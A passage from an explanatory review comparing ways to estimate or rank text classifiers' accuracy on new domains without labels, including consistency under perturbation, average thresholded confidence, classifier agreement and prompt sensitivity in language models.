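The training made both models much more stable and slightly less accurate. RoBERTa also became worse at detecting changes that matter. A consistency score based on synonyms would probably rank the retrained RoBERTa above the normal one, although its accuracy is 1.6 points lower. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model to represent text with antonyms differently from the original text. The best version for RoBERTa had 87.4% accuracy and success rates of 27.5% for synonyms and 33.0% for antonyms. All these tests used genres in MultiNLI's training data, so they don't show what happens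 on new domains.

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, tested NLI models on other datasets. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI in five ways: normally, with MultiNLI added, with EDA copies added, with a method that reduces the influence of known shortcuts, and on only the 10% of pairs that were hardest for simple classifiers. The table gives accuracies in percent, separating the three test sets designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut from the seven others. The last column is for SNLI pairs altered in six ways.

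| Training | SNLI | Seven other sets | Word-overlap sets | Altered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.6 | 68.4 | 46.1 | 79.7 |
| Additional data | 87.8 | 68.7 | 50.8 | 80.0 |
| EDA copies | 87.2 | 68.5 | 50.7 | 80.0 |
| Shortcut reduction | 81.8 | 68.6 | 51.2 | 80.1 |
| Filtered data | 62.6 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 64.3 |

Gokhale and colleagues report that all four modifications improve accuracy outside SNLI, and that filtering helps most but harms robustness. Almost all of the improvement comes from the word-overlap test sets. On the other seven test sets, no method changed average accuracy by more than about 0.3 points.

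The harm to robustness is also not entirely clear, because the study measures robustness by accuracy on altered texts, not by how often the prediction stays the same. The filtered model was already right on only 62.6% of the unaltered SNLI pairs and lost no accuracy when the texts were altered, while the normal model lost about 10 points. These figures don't show which model was more consistent, but they show that accuracy on altered texts from the training domain can be a poor guide to accuracy on other domains. In the other tasks, question answering and digit recognition, filtering lowered both robustness and accuracy on new data, and more training data usually helped.

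### Warning signs

Most of these failures leave traces that a user can look for before trusting a high score.

Counting the predicted labels can help identify a classifier that gives nearly the same label whatever the input. If a classifier predicts "neutral" for 85% of the new pairs and the others in the pool do so for 30% to 40%, it may have this problem. The new domain could really contain more neutral pairs, but reading a sample gives a rough estimate of how many. If at most 40% are neutral, at least 45% of all its predictions must be wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 55%.

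Computing the score separately for each predicted label can reveal differences that don't show in the overall score. If 80% of predictions are "neutral" and score 0.99, while entailments score 0.82 and contradictions 0.85, the overall score is 0.96, mostly because of the neutral predictions. Some difference between labels is normal, since a small change to the text easily breaks an entailment, so it helps to compare each label's score with its score on the training domain.

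**Users can perturb the premise and the hypothesis separately.** A consistency score of exactly 1 when only the premise changes suggests that the classifier ignores the premise. A good classifier may also score close to 1 if the changes are small, so replacing the premise with a random one, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a stronger test. They checked 50 such pairs from MultiNLI and found that the original prediction should have changed in all of them. If a classifier keeps predicting contradiction with an unrelated premise, it must be relying on the hypothesis. The test needs predictions other than "neutral", so it can't be used on a classifier that always predicts "neutral". For reviews, users can replace brand names with others and count how often the predicted rating changes.

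Comparing several generators can reveal wrong rankings. If two generators order 30% of the classifier pairs differently, one of them is wrong about each of those pairs, so at least one orders 15% or more of all pairs wrongly. This comparison matters most far from the training data, as with RoBERTa on MedNLI, where EDA gave a useful ranking and random replacement did not. Agreement between generators is weaker evidence, because a classifier that always predicts the same label scores 1 with all of them. Perturbations that change the correct label can also cause the same ranking errors with several generators.

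**Labeling a few of the most stable texts can reveal a classifier that is consistently wrong.** The user can draw 40 texts at random from those where all eleven versions received the same prediction, and have someone label the originals without seeing that prediction. If the classifier is right about only 60% of such texts, the chance that it gets 34 or more of the 40 right is less than one in a thousand. The sample is too small to tell two good classifiers apart.

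## Consistency compared with confidence and agreement

Besides consistency, the main ways to judge a classifier on a new domain without labels use the classifier's confidence or how often separately trained classifiers agree. These methods don't require perturbing texts, but they need information that a consistency score doesn't.

### Average confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.80 are correct. A calibrated classifier's average confidence on new texts equals its expected accuracy and takes only one call per text to compute. But neural networks are often overconfident, and usually more so on unfamiliar data.

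The difference of confidences corrects for overconfidence that the classifier already shows on its own domain. The user measures accuracy and average confidence on labelled source texts that were not part of the training data, then average confidence on the new texts, and computes

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (source confidence − new confidence).

Suppose the book-review classifier is right on 80% of held-out book reviews, with an average confidence of 0.88. On the comments about kitchen tools, its average confidence is 0.81. Confidence is 7 points lower, so the accuracy estimate is also 7 points lower, at 73%. This assumes the classifier is overconfident by 8 points on tools, just as it is on books. If it is overconfident by 15 points on tools, its true accuracy is 66%.

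### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts the confident predictions instead of averaging all the confidences. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out, labelled source texts. Suppose it is 80%.
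2. Find the confidence threshold that 80% of these source texts exceed.
3. Run the classifier on the new texts and count how many exceed the same threshold. If 66% do, the estimated accuracy is 66%.

The texts above the threshold need not be the ones that the classifier gets right. For any threshold,

accuracy = share above the threshold − share above it but wrong + share below it but right.

ATC sets its threshold so that, on the source texts, the share of texts above it but classified wrongly equals the share below it but classified correctly, and the two cancel out. The estimate is exact on the new domain if these shares are equal there too. If 9% of the tool comments are above the threshold but wrong, and 5% are below it but right, the true accuracy is 66 − 9 + 5 = 62%, so the estimate of 66% is 4 points too high.

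Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, across several kinds of shift and network. A variant follows the same steps but replaces the confidence with the negative entropy of all the label probabilities.

### Agreement between classifiers

Consistency compares one classifier's predictions for several versions of a text, while agreement compares several classifiers' predictions for a single version. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement to estimate accuracy. In simplified form, the user trains several classifiers on the source domain and measures how often each pair predicts the same label on source texts and on new texts. Neither measurement needs the correct labels.

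Three classifiers form three pairs. Suppose that these agree on 86%, 82% and 78% of the book reviews, and on 77%, 71% and 65% of the tool comments. The three points lie on the line

agreement on tools = 1.5 × agreement on books − 0.52.

The method assumes that the same line converts accuracy on books into accuracy on tools. A classifier with 80% accuracy on books would then have an accuracy of 1.5 × 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.68, or 68%, on tools. The new texts determine the slope and intercept, so the user doesn't need a line fitted on another labelled domain.

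The assumption can fail without any visible sign. If all the classifiers have learned to give five stars to anything from the publisher Kestrel, they will agree on the Kestrel tools and all be wrong, so their agreement will stay high even though their accuracy has fallen.

### Ranking text classifiers

Ng and colleagues ranked the same text classifiers with both versions of ATC and with the consistency score. The table gives Micro τ, with the entropy version of ATC first and the confidence version second. The last two columns show the consistency score with the worst and best of the four perturbation generators.

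| New domain and classifiers | ATC | Consistency, worst generator | Consistency, best generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, RoBERTa | 0.691 / 0.705 | 0.801 | 0.829 |
| Amazon reviews, convolutional | 0.633 / 0.634 | 0.501 | 0.689 |
| MultiNLI, RoBERTa | 0.541 / 0.567 | 0.647 | 0.757 |
| MultiNLI, convolutional | 0.446 / 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.534 |
| Drugs.com, RoBERTa | 0.356 / 0.436 | 0.715 | 0.816 |
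| Drugs.com, convolutional | 0.495 / 0.506 | 0.373 | 0.567 |
| MedNLI, RoBERTa | 0.345 / 0.354 | 0.012 | 0.540 |
| MedNLI, convolutional | −0.107 / −0.106 | 0.080 | 0.247 |

With the best generator, consistency outperforms the other measures in every row, but a user without labels can't know which generator is best. For the convolutional networks on reviews, ATC ranked better than consistency did with either backtranslation or random replacement. For RoBERTa on reviews, consistency ordered about 90% of pairs correctly even with the worst generator, compared with 85% for ATC.

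The 0.757 for RoBERTa on MultiNLI comes from EDA and conflicts with the paper's appendix, so SSMBA's 0.730 is the safer figure to compare with ATC's 0.567. The appendix also has different values for ATC, but none would put ATC ahead of the best generator.

On new domains, ATC's ability to rank RoBERTa classifiers by accuracy falls much more than consistency's does. On each NLI classifier's own training domain, ATC's τ was 0.739 to 0.748, close to the 0.771 for consistency under SSMBA perturbations. On new genres, τ among classifiers with the same training domain fell to between 0.557 and 0.581 for ATC, but only to 0.750 for SSMBA. On Drugs.com medicine reviews, ATC ordered at most 72% of pairs of RoBERTa classifiers correctly, and consistency ordered up to 91%.

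Ng and colleagues conclude that classifiers become poorly calibrated far from their training data. If overconfidence grew equally for all classifiers, it would do little harm to a ranking of them, so it presumably grows more for some than for others.

ATC ranked RoBERTa classifiers trained on Kindle reviews reasonably well on books and films, with τ between 0.644 and 0.729, but poorly on pet products, where its τ was 0.211 with entropy and 0.337 with confidence. SSMBA reached 0.913 on pet products. A user would have had no warning of ATC's drop, because users can't infer the confidences on pet products from the ranking on the source domain.

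Ng and colleagues do not report how well source accuracy ranks text classifiers, though anyone with the labelled source texts that ATC requires can calculate it. If a shop has trained ten classifiers on book reviews, the one that does best on held-out book reviews may well do best on reviews of tools. Kalita and Singh found that 13 image networks ranked in almost the same order by accuracy on ordinary images as by accuracy on corrupted ones (Spearman's ρ = 0.99). Ng and colleagues' pools include many classifiers trained on partly random labels, and source accuracy might be just as good as consistency for detecting them.

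### Estimates and comparisons between domains

ATC has a practical advantage for estimating accuracy because it outputs an accuracy estimate directly. Converting a consistency score to an accuracy requires a fitted line, and fitting that line requires labels from the new domain or a similar one.

The published errors for text don't measure this advantage. Ng and colleagues treated ATC's estimates as scores and evaluated them the same way as the consistency scores, presumably by fitting a line to them too. The average errors for RoBERTa were 2.26 to 2.38 points on reviews and 2.10 to 2.22 points on NLI, compared with 1.29 and 1.19 points for SSMBA. Someone without labels from the new domain would have to use ATC's estimates uncorrected, and the errors could be larger.

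For convolutional networks on reviews, ATC had a higher R² than SSMBA (0.76 compared with 0.66) but also a larger average error (about 2.5 points compared with 1.9). The average error is the better guide, since R² doesn't seem to measure the quality of the predictions. (A summary table in the appendix gives ATC's R² as 0.53, but the values for the 90 pairs of domains average 0.76.)

ATC is no better than consistency at predicting which domain a single classifier will do worst on. Its τ was about 0.54 for the convolutional networks on reviews, and between 0.22 and 0.24 for RoBERTa on reviews and for both architectures on NLI. Consistency measured with the best generator did slightly better than ATC in three of these four cases and clearly better for RoBERTa on NLI (0.440). With SSMBA, it did worse than ATC in three of the four. None of these values would justify skipping a small labelled sample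 from each domain.

### Ranking different architectures together

ATC has a clear lead when the pool contains both RoBERTa classifiers and convolutional networks. The table gives τ for these mixed pools. The "mixed pairs" columns give estimates of how often each method correctly ordered a RoBERTa classifier and a convolutional network.

| Method | Reviews, τ | Reviews, mixed pairs (%) | NLI, τ | NLI, mixed pairs (%) |
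|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, with confidence | 0.663 | 88 | 0.636 | 100 |
| SSMBA | 0.588 | 60 | 0.301 | 40 |
| EDA | 0.512 | 50 | 0.572 | 83 |
| Backtranslation | 0.523 | 79 | 0.563 | 88 |
| Random replacement | 0.537 | 73 | 0.401 | 66 |

The percentages follow from the published values. In a pool where a share c of the classifiers are convolutional and the rest are RoBERTa,

τ = c² × τ_conv + (1 − c)² × τ_RoBERTa + 2c(1 − c) × τ_mixed.

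For reviews, c is about 0.88, so only 21% of the pairs are mixed. Inserting SSMBA's values gives 0.588 = 0.773 × 0.689 + 0.015 × 0.829 + 0.212 × τ_mixed. This makes τ_mixed about 0.20, so 60% of the mixed pairs are in the right order. The percentages are approximate, since some of the published τ values may contain errors or come from a slightly different pool.

On NLI, ATC apparently ordered nearly every mixed pair correctly. These pairs are easy, because RoBERTa is so much better at NLI than a small convolutional network that choosing between them doesn't require a score. SSMBA still got about 60% of them wrong.

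One possible reason is that when a perturbation changes the correct label, consistency scores fall most for classifiers that detect the change, and RoBERTa is more likely to detect it than a convolutional network. Architectures may also differ in how much their outputs change when the correct label stays the same. In either case, the line relating consistency to accuracy would have a different intercept for each architecture, as it does for each domain. Ng and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

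Kalita and Singh likewise warn that consistency scores are not directly comparable across architectures. A developer choosing among several architectures could use consistency to find the best classifier of each architecture, then compare those classifiers using ATC or a labelled sample.

### Detecting single errors

Kalita and Singh asked whether consistency can be used to identify a network's wrong predictions, and whether it adds information beyond confidence. They tested image classifiers with six mild alterations, such as rotating the image by two degrees. Their consistency score is the average of two parts: the share of altered copies that keep the original prediction, and one minus the average change in confidence.

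They prove that an alteration can change the predicted label only if the margin was small to begin with. A network gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The margin γ is the gap between the two highest logits for the unaltered input. Let a be the predicted label, b another label, z their logits, and Δ the changes in the logits that the alteration causes. Label b can overtake a only if

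z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a.

Rearranging this gives

γ ≤ z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof doesn't depend on images, so a review can serve as an example. Suppose a classifier gives four stars a logit of 3.0, three stars a logit of 2.2, and the other ratings much lower logits. The margin is 0.8. If a perturbation lowers the four-star logit by 0.3 and raises the three-star logit by 0.4, then ‖Δ‖ = 0.5. The label can't change, because √2 × 0.5 is about 0.71, which is less than the margin.

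A changed label therefore indicates a small margin, which is already visible in the classifier's output for the original input. Consistency can add information only through the size and direction of the changes Δ. If, among inputs with the same original logits, Δ is independent of whether the prediction is correct, then no combination of consistency and logits can detect errors better than the logits alone.

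Kalita and Singh tested a version of this condition. They grouped images by margin and checked whether the size of the changes still separated right from wrong predictions. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The size of the changes had an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, so on ordinary images it added almost no information once the margin was known.

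Confidence also detected errors better than the consistency score. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.876 for confidence and 0.819 for the consistency score, a difference of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). Computing the consistency score took about 8 to 15 times as long as computing confidence. The share of unchanged predictions, the part of the score closest to neighborhood invariance, had an AUROC of only 0.700 by itself. For 14 networks trained from scratch on the target images, the full consistency score was only 0.016 below confidence.

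On these 14 networks, averaging the confidences over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image did beat using the original image's confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.939 compared with 0.920. A user who has already run a classifier on ten perturbed copies of each text might try averaging its confidences over them, though this result covers only images.

Consistency added information where noise had made the networks overconfident. On four kinds of image noise, confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 points on average, and the consistency score had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most useful single alteration. It removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

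However, the gain from adding consistency to confidence didn't carry over to other shifts. It was 0.13 when Kalita and Singh trained the combination on labelled images with the same kind of noise as the test images. When they trained it on other families of corruption and tested it on noise, the gain was 0.002, which is not significant. For blurred images, the combination was worse than confidence alone by 0.046. A user would need labelled examples of the new shift to benefit.

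### Why the two studies need not conflict

Finding single errors and ranking classifiers are different problems. An error detector compares different inputs for the same classifier, while a ranking compares averages for different classifiers. These two invented classifiers show how confidence can do well at one and badly at the other:

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence | Consistency score |
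|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| B | 67 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Within each classifier, high-confidence predictions may be right far more often than low-confidence ones, so confidence is a good way to detect errors. But average confidence wrongly ranks A above B, while the consistency score ranks them correctly.

This can happen because confidence depends on the scale of the logits but consistency doesn't. If an NLI classifier's logits are 2, 1 and 0, its confidence is 0.67. Doubling all its logits raises the confidence to 0.87 but changes no prediction for any version of any text, so the consistency score stays the same. The proof about margins still holds, since γ and ‖Δ‖ both double.

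ATC removes much of this effect by setting a separate threshold for each classifier. But it can't correct for overconfidence that grows more for some classifiers than for others on the new domain, and consistency had its largest lead on text in those cases.

The studies overlap on one point, because Kalita and Singh also estimated accuracy on whole sets of corrupted images. ATC's estimates were off by 4.9 points on average, and those from average confidence by 9.1. Replacing confidence with the consistency score in ATC raised the error to 12.4 points. On this evidence, confidence is better for estimating accuracy without labels from the new domain. The test is weak evidence about ranking, because estimates can be 12 points too high for every classifier and still rank them correctly.

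### A comparison of ten methods

In a larger comparison, *ODP-Bench* (2025), Yu, Li and colleagues tested ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They ranked models of different architectures together, which they consider more realistic than earlier tests within one architecture, where correlations often exceeded 0.95. For each dataset, they computed Spearman's ρ between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called the method effective if ρ was above 0.7.

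Only two of the datasets contain text. Amazon reviews have five labels, and CivilComments, a set of online comments, has two. There are 39 models for the Amazon dataset and 30 for CivilComments. Yu and colleagues didn't run neighborhood invariance on either dataset. The table gives the number of image datasets on which each of four methods was effective, and ρ for the text datasets.

| Method | Image sets with artificial corruptions (of 4) | Other image sets (of 23) | Amazon, ρ | CivilComments, ρ |
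|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | 14 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| ATC | 3 | 14 | 0.749 | 0.806 |
| Neighborhood invariance | 3 | 12 | not tested | not tested |
| Difference of confidences | 2 | 3 | −0.225 | −0.096 |

Agreement was the best of the ten methods on both text datasets, slightly ahead of ATC. These ρ values aren't comparable with the τ values for consistency. If scores and accuracies follow a normal distribution, a ρ of 0.81 corresponds to a τ of about 0.62, and a ρ of 0.75 to about 0.55. The models and the shift between training and test data also differ. Whether agreement or consistency ranks text classifiers better is therefore an open question.

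The difference of confidences may do poorly because Yu and colleagues define it as only the change in average confidence, leaving out source accuracy. If confidence falls by as much as accuracy, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 73% gets a lower score than one that falls from 70% to 65%, although the first is more accurate on the new data. Adding the source accuracy, as in the formula above, would rank the two correctly.

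Most of the ten methods failed on natural shifts, such as a change of camera, hospital or image style. On average, six methods were effective on a dataset with artificial corruptions, but only about three were effective on the others. The four better methods were neighborhood invariance, ATC, agreement and a method that compares the distributions of predicted and true labels, but even these failed on many datasets.

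On a chest X-ray dataset, neighborhood invariance had a ρ of −0.786, so more consistent networks were usually less accurate. This dataset tests networks on the patient group they classify least accurately. Yu and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to shortcuts that make networks overconfident about particular groups. In celebrity photographs, for example, networks learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently misclassify blond men. When Yu and colleagues split a dataset by object category, which involves no such shortcut, the ρ for neighborhood invariance was between 0.760 and 0.851.

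Consistency was clearly better in one case, on photographs chosen because a network had misclassified them. Neighborhood invariance had a ρ of 0.818 there, compared with 0.503 for ATC and 0.197 for agreement. Ng and colleagues found a similar gap on the same photographs, with a τ of 0.586 for consistency and at most 0.248 for ATC. Such photographs tend to mislead many networks at once, so neither the networks' confidence nor their agreement predicts accuracy well.

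### Choosing a method

The table summarizes what each method requires. None of them needs labels from the new domain, except to convert a consistency score into an accuracy estimate.

| Method | Labelled source texts | Confidences | Several classifiers | Calls per new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Difference of confidences | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| ATC | yes | yes | no | 1 |
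| Agreement | yes | no | yes | 1 per classifier |
| Consistency | no | no | no | 2 or more |

A company that rents a classifier and receives only a predicted label for each text can still measure the classifier's consistency. It can't use average thresholded confidence (ATC), because it has neither the classifier's confidences nor the provider's held-out source texts.

Consistency is the best-supported method for ranking text classifiers of the same architecture, especially on distant domains such as medicine reviews. If labelled source texts are available, comparing this ranking with the one given by source accuracy is a useful check. If the classifiers have different architectures, ATC is the better choice.

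A developer with source labels can estimate accuracy with ATC, or with agreement if several classifiers are available. If the two estimates for the tool comments are 66% and 75%, at least one is off by 4.5 points or more, which is a good reason to label a sample of the comments.

The shop should have a person start by reading the comments on which the classifier's confidence is lowest. If the service doesn't return confidences, the comments whose perturbed copies receive different labels are a reasonable substitute, though probably a weaker one.

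## Language models prompted to classify

The classifiers discussed so far learned their task from labelled texts. The shop could instead send each comment to a general language model with an instruction, such as "How many stars did this reviewer give, from one to five? Answer with a number." The instruction and comment together form the prompt, which can also include a few labelled reviews as examples. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning, although the model's parameters don't change. The consistency score is as easy to compute for a prompted model as for a trained classifier, but harder to interpret.

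A general language model is trained on a huge mixture of texts rather than a single domain, so "new domain" no longer has a clear meaning. A shop that uses the model to classify comments about kitchen tools can't know whether the training texts included many such comments or none.

A language model's training data may have included public reviews with their ratings, or the sentence pairs of MultiNLI with their labels. A model that has memorised a review can give the right rating without judging the text, but may not recall the rating when the review is reworded. The model would then be accurate on the originals but inconsistent across their versions, and its accuracy on public reviews would be a poor guide to its accuracy on a shop's unpublished comments. Public labelled domains are therefore less useful for testing how well consistency predicts accuracy. Private texts are safer, as are texts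 newer than the model's training data.

A prompted model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually samples its words at random. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, removes most of this variation. Finally, the model may give an answer that isn't on the list of labels, such as "mostly positive". It's best to count such answers as an extra label. If we dropped them, a model that failed to give a listed label for half of a review's versions could still get a perfect consistency score.

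### Three kinds of variation

The table shows invented results for the instruction above applied to the review "Sturdy little peeler, though the handle gets slippery when wet". It covers eleven answers obtained in each of three ways, and the first two rows use greedy decoding.

| What varies | Example | Answers | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review | "Solid little peeler, but the grip gets slick when wet." | 10 × four stars, 1 × three | 0.91 |
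| The instruction | "Rate this customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5." | 6 × four stars, 4 × three, 1 × five | 0.55 |
| Nothing (random sampling) | the same prompt eleven times | 8 × four stars, 2 × three, 1 × five | 0.73 |

The first row shows that the rating hardly depends on the reviewer's choice of words, and the second row shows that it depends a lot on how the shop asks for it. The third row estimates the probabilities the model gives to each rating. If the model gives four stars a probability of 0.7, about 70% of the runs will return four stars.

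Only the first row matches neighborhood invariance, which keeps the classifier fixed and changes the text. For a prompted model, the classifier consists of the model, the instruction, any examples and the decoding method. Changing the instruction therefore creates a new classifier, so the second row is closer to agreement between classifiers. The third row is closer to confidence.

Random sampling can distort the first measurement. Suppose the model gives four stars a probability of 0.7 however the review is worded. The score is then 1 with greedy decoding but about 0.7 with random sampling.

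*Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of altered prompts, confirms that it matters which part of a prompt changes. More capable models also lose accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, lost about as much as openly available models when words changed or context was added, but was fairly robust to padding.

### Changing the instruction or the examples

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, left the text to be classified unchanged and altered the rest of the prompt, which contained an instruction and four labelled examples. They replaced the instruction with one that other people had written for the same task, dropped words from the original or paraphrased it automatically, or reordered the examples. Sensitivity was the share of altered prompts that changed the original prediction. They tested two language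 models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, on ten classification datasets, of which four contain reviews and none is an NLI dataset.

They first had to correct for label bias, a model's tendency to favour one label whatever the prompt. On WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, new instructions changed only 1% of GPT-J's predictions. A correction for label bias, which needs 1,000 unlabelled texts, raised this figure to 45%. The model had looked stable because it almost always gave the same answer. However, on Amazon reviews with two labels, the correction lowered the figure from 21% to 10%, so label bias doesn't always make a model look more stable.

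After the correction, sensitive predictions were wrong more often than insensitive ones. The table gives the correlations between sensitivity and accuracy for GPT-J on reviews, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

| Reviews | Labels | Other people's instructions | Automatic changes | Order of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2 | −0.55 | −0.39 | −0.46 |
| Yelp | 2 | −0.61 | −0.41 | −0.52 |
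| Rotten Tomatoes | 2 | −0.49 | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Yelp | 5 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −0.26 |

The relation is weakest for five-star ratings, the task Ng and colleagues used. GPT-Neo's correlations on this task were even weaker, between −0.14 and −0.21. One reason may be that a model can make the same error consistently, such as giving four stars to a five-star review.

These correlations compare texts, not models, so they concern the detection of single errors. Sensitivity to the instruction detected these errors better than confidence did. When the models could decline to answer, using sensitivity to choose which texts to skip improved the results by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point measure that combines accuracy with the share of texts answered. Kalita and Singh found the opposite for images, where confidence detected errors better than consistency did. Chen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model's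 probabilities also depend too much on the prompt, which makes confidence unreliable on tasks where predictions are sensitive.

Part of the sensitivity to prompt wording may arise because rewording a prompt can change the question. "Is this product review positive?" and "Based on this review, would the user recommend this product?" can have different correct answers, just as perturbing a review can change its correct rating.

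### Changing the text

The closest match to the work on trained classifiers comes from Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* They altered the text itself and calculated

s = 1 − f_m/(n + 1),

where n is the number of altered versions and f_m is how often the most common answer occurs among all n + 1 versions, including the original. For a single text, 1 − s is therefore exactly μ. Their five main datasets include short film reviews (SST2), MultiNLI, and RTE, an NLI dataset with two labels. They ran six models, from the 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 to GPT-3.5, with several prompts each.

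Across the combinations of model and prompt, average sensitivity correlated at −0.88 with average accuracy. Lu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity can serve as a proxy for accuracy when there are no labels. But this result came from random sampling at a temperature of 0.8, so the measured sensitivity reflects both the effect of rewording and the model's uncertainty about a single text. With greedy decoding, the correlation was −0.55, and sensitivity accounts for about 30% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 77% under random sampling.

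The pool of prompts also makes accuracy unusually easy to predict, because the prompts differ more than any a shop would have to choose between. Two of them contain the correct answer. One of these reduced the sensitivity of a model called GPT-JT from 28% to almost 0 on the film reviews, because the model could copy the answer. Another prompt consists of labelled examples without any instruction. On MultiNLI, greedy decoding with this prompt gave accuracies of only 3% to 26%, below the 33% that random guessing among three labels would achieve.

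Comparisons between ordinary prompts are less encouraging:

- On RTE, an automatically generated instruction made GPT-3.5 more accurate than a handwritten one (75.1% compared with 69.3%) but also more sensitive (0.160 compared with 0.138). Consistency would have picked the worse prompt.
- Asking three of the models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 72.9% and sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.270. With random sampling, a longer answer may simply offer more opportunities to reach a different conclusion.
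- On the film reviews, GPT-JT had almost the same sensitivity with two prompts, 28.2% and 28.8%, although its accuracy with greedy decoding was 78% with one and 54% with the other.

Ranking models by sensitivity can also fail to show which are more accurate. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the smallest Flan-T5 was the least sensitive of the six models, but with the handwritten instruction it was right only 26% of the time, where guessing would get 20%. Poor perturbations may partly explain this, since 44 of the 223 altered questions that the researchers inspected in this dataset were garbled.

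Lu and colleagues also measured how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output. For GPT-JT on the film reviews, a token in the surrounding prompt had, on average, about four times the influence of a token in the review. They suggest that models may rely on similar examples memorized in training, and so less on the text they are given. If so, a model's answers could be stable partly because the text has little influence on them.

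### Adding a sentence before the question

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) add a sentence on the same topic before a question instead of rewording the question. The added sentence is meant to leave the answer unchanged. For example, they put a sentence about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace.

The model answers the original question 30 times and versions with added sentences another 30 times. Cross-contextual consistency is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If we applied the idea to a review, four stars might make up 80% of the original answers and 60% of the others, with three stars making up the rest. With a simple distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, the result is

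1 − (|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.2 − 0.4|)/2 = 0.8.

Wu and colleagues mainly use a more complex distance that also works for long answers, but report that a simpler one gives similar results.

Cross-contextual consistency can be much higher than μ. If a model splits its answers evenly between three and four stars, both with and without the added sentence, its cross-contextual consistency is 1 because the shares don't change, but its μ would be close to 0.5.

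The study concerns question answering, factual writing and programming, not sentiment analysis or NLI. Sixteen models ran on all six benchmarks. The table shows the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) of three methods for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | Paraphrased questions | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
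| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

The added sentence works best on every benchmark, but all three methods do worst on the last two. These are multiple-choice tests, the format most similar to choosing a star rating or an NLI label. On the statistics questions, models often repeated the same wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues attribute to shared misconceptions.

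Paraphrasing, the method closest to neighborhood invariance, performs worst of the three throughout the table. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change the meaning, but the results don't show how well carefully checked paraphrases would do. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes such a check. One language model writes paraphrases, a program removes those that share 80% or more of their words with the original, and another model judges whether the meaning is the same.

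To check that the added sentences were neutral, Wu and colleagues ran 26 models on the statistics questions, with 30 answers per question in each condition. They subtracted the number of correct answers without the added sentences from the number with them. The differences centred near zero for every model, so the sentences did not systematically help or mislead. The researchers acknowledge that individual sentences could still have done so. For example, the average would also be zero if half of the sentences added five correct answers and the other half removed five.

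For sentiment classification and NLI, the neutrality of the added sentences would have to be checked again. A sentence placed before a review could look like part of it, and a sentence added to an NLI premise can turn a neutral pair into an entailment. The method also requires many model calls, since 60 answers per text amount to 120,000 calls for 2,000 comments.

### What researchers have and haven't tested

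In their 2025 survey, Novikova and colleagues list question answering, summarization, NLI and reasoning as the most common tasks in consistency research, and note that sentiment prediction is largely neglected. About a third of the studies use their own tasks. For NLI, "consistency" can also mean following a logical rule. If A entails B and B entails C, a consistent model should predict that A entails C. Testing this needs no labels, but it doesn't measure whether a model's answer stays the same when the text is reworded.

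Some newer measures require labels. *RoParQ* (2025) asks each question in three wordings, calculates the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across them, and averages this over all the questions. The score is −log₂ of the average, so a higher score means less variation in accuracy. This score can miss inconsistency, because a model that answers "neutral", "contradiction" and "neutral" when the correct label is entailment has an accuracy of 0 on all three wordings, and so a deviation of 0. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes the same problem with measures based on the spread of accuracy across prompt templates. Neighborhood invariance would detect the inconsistency in this example, because the most common answer has a share of only 2/3.

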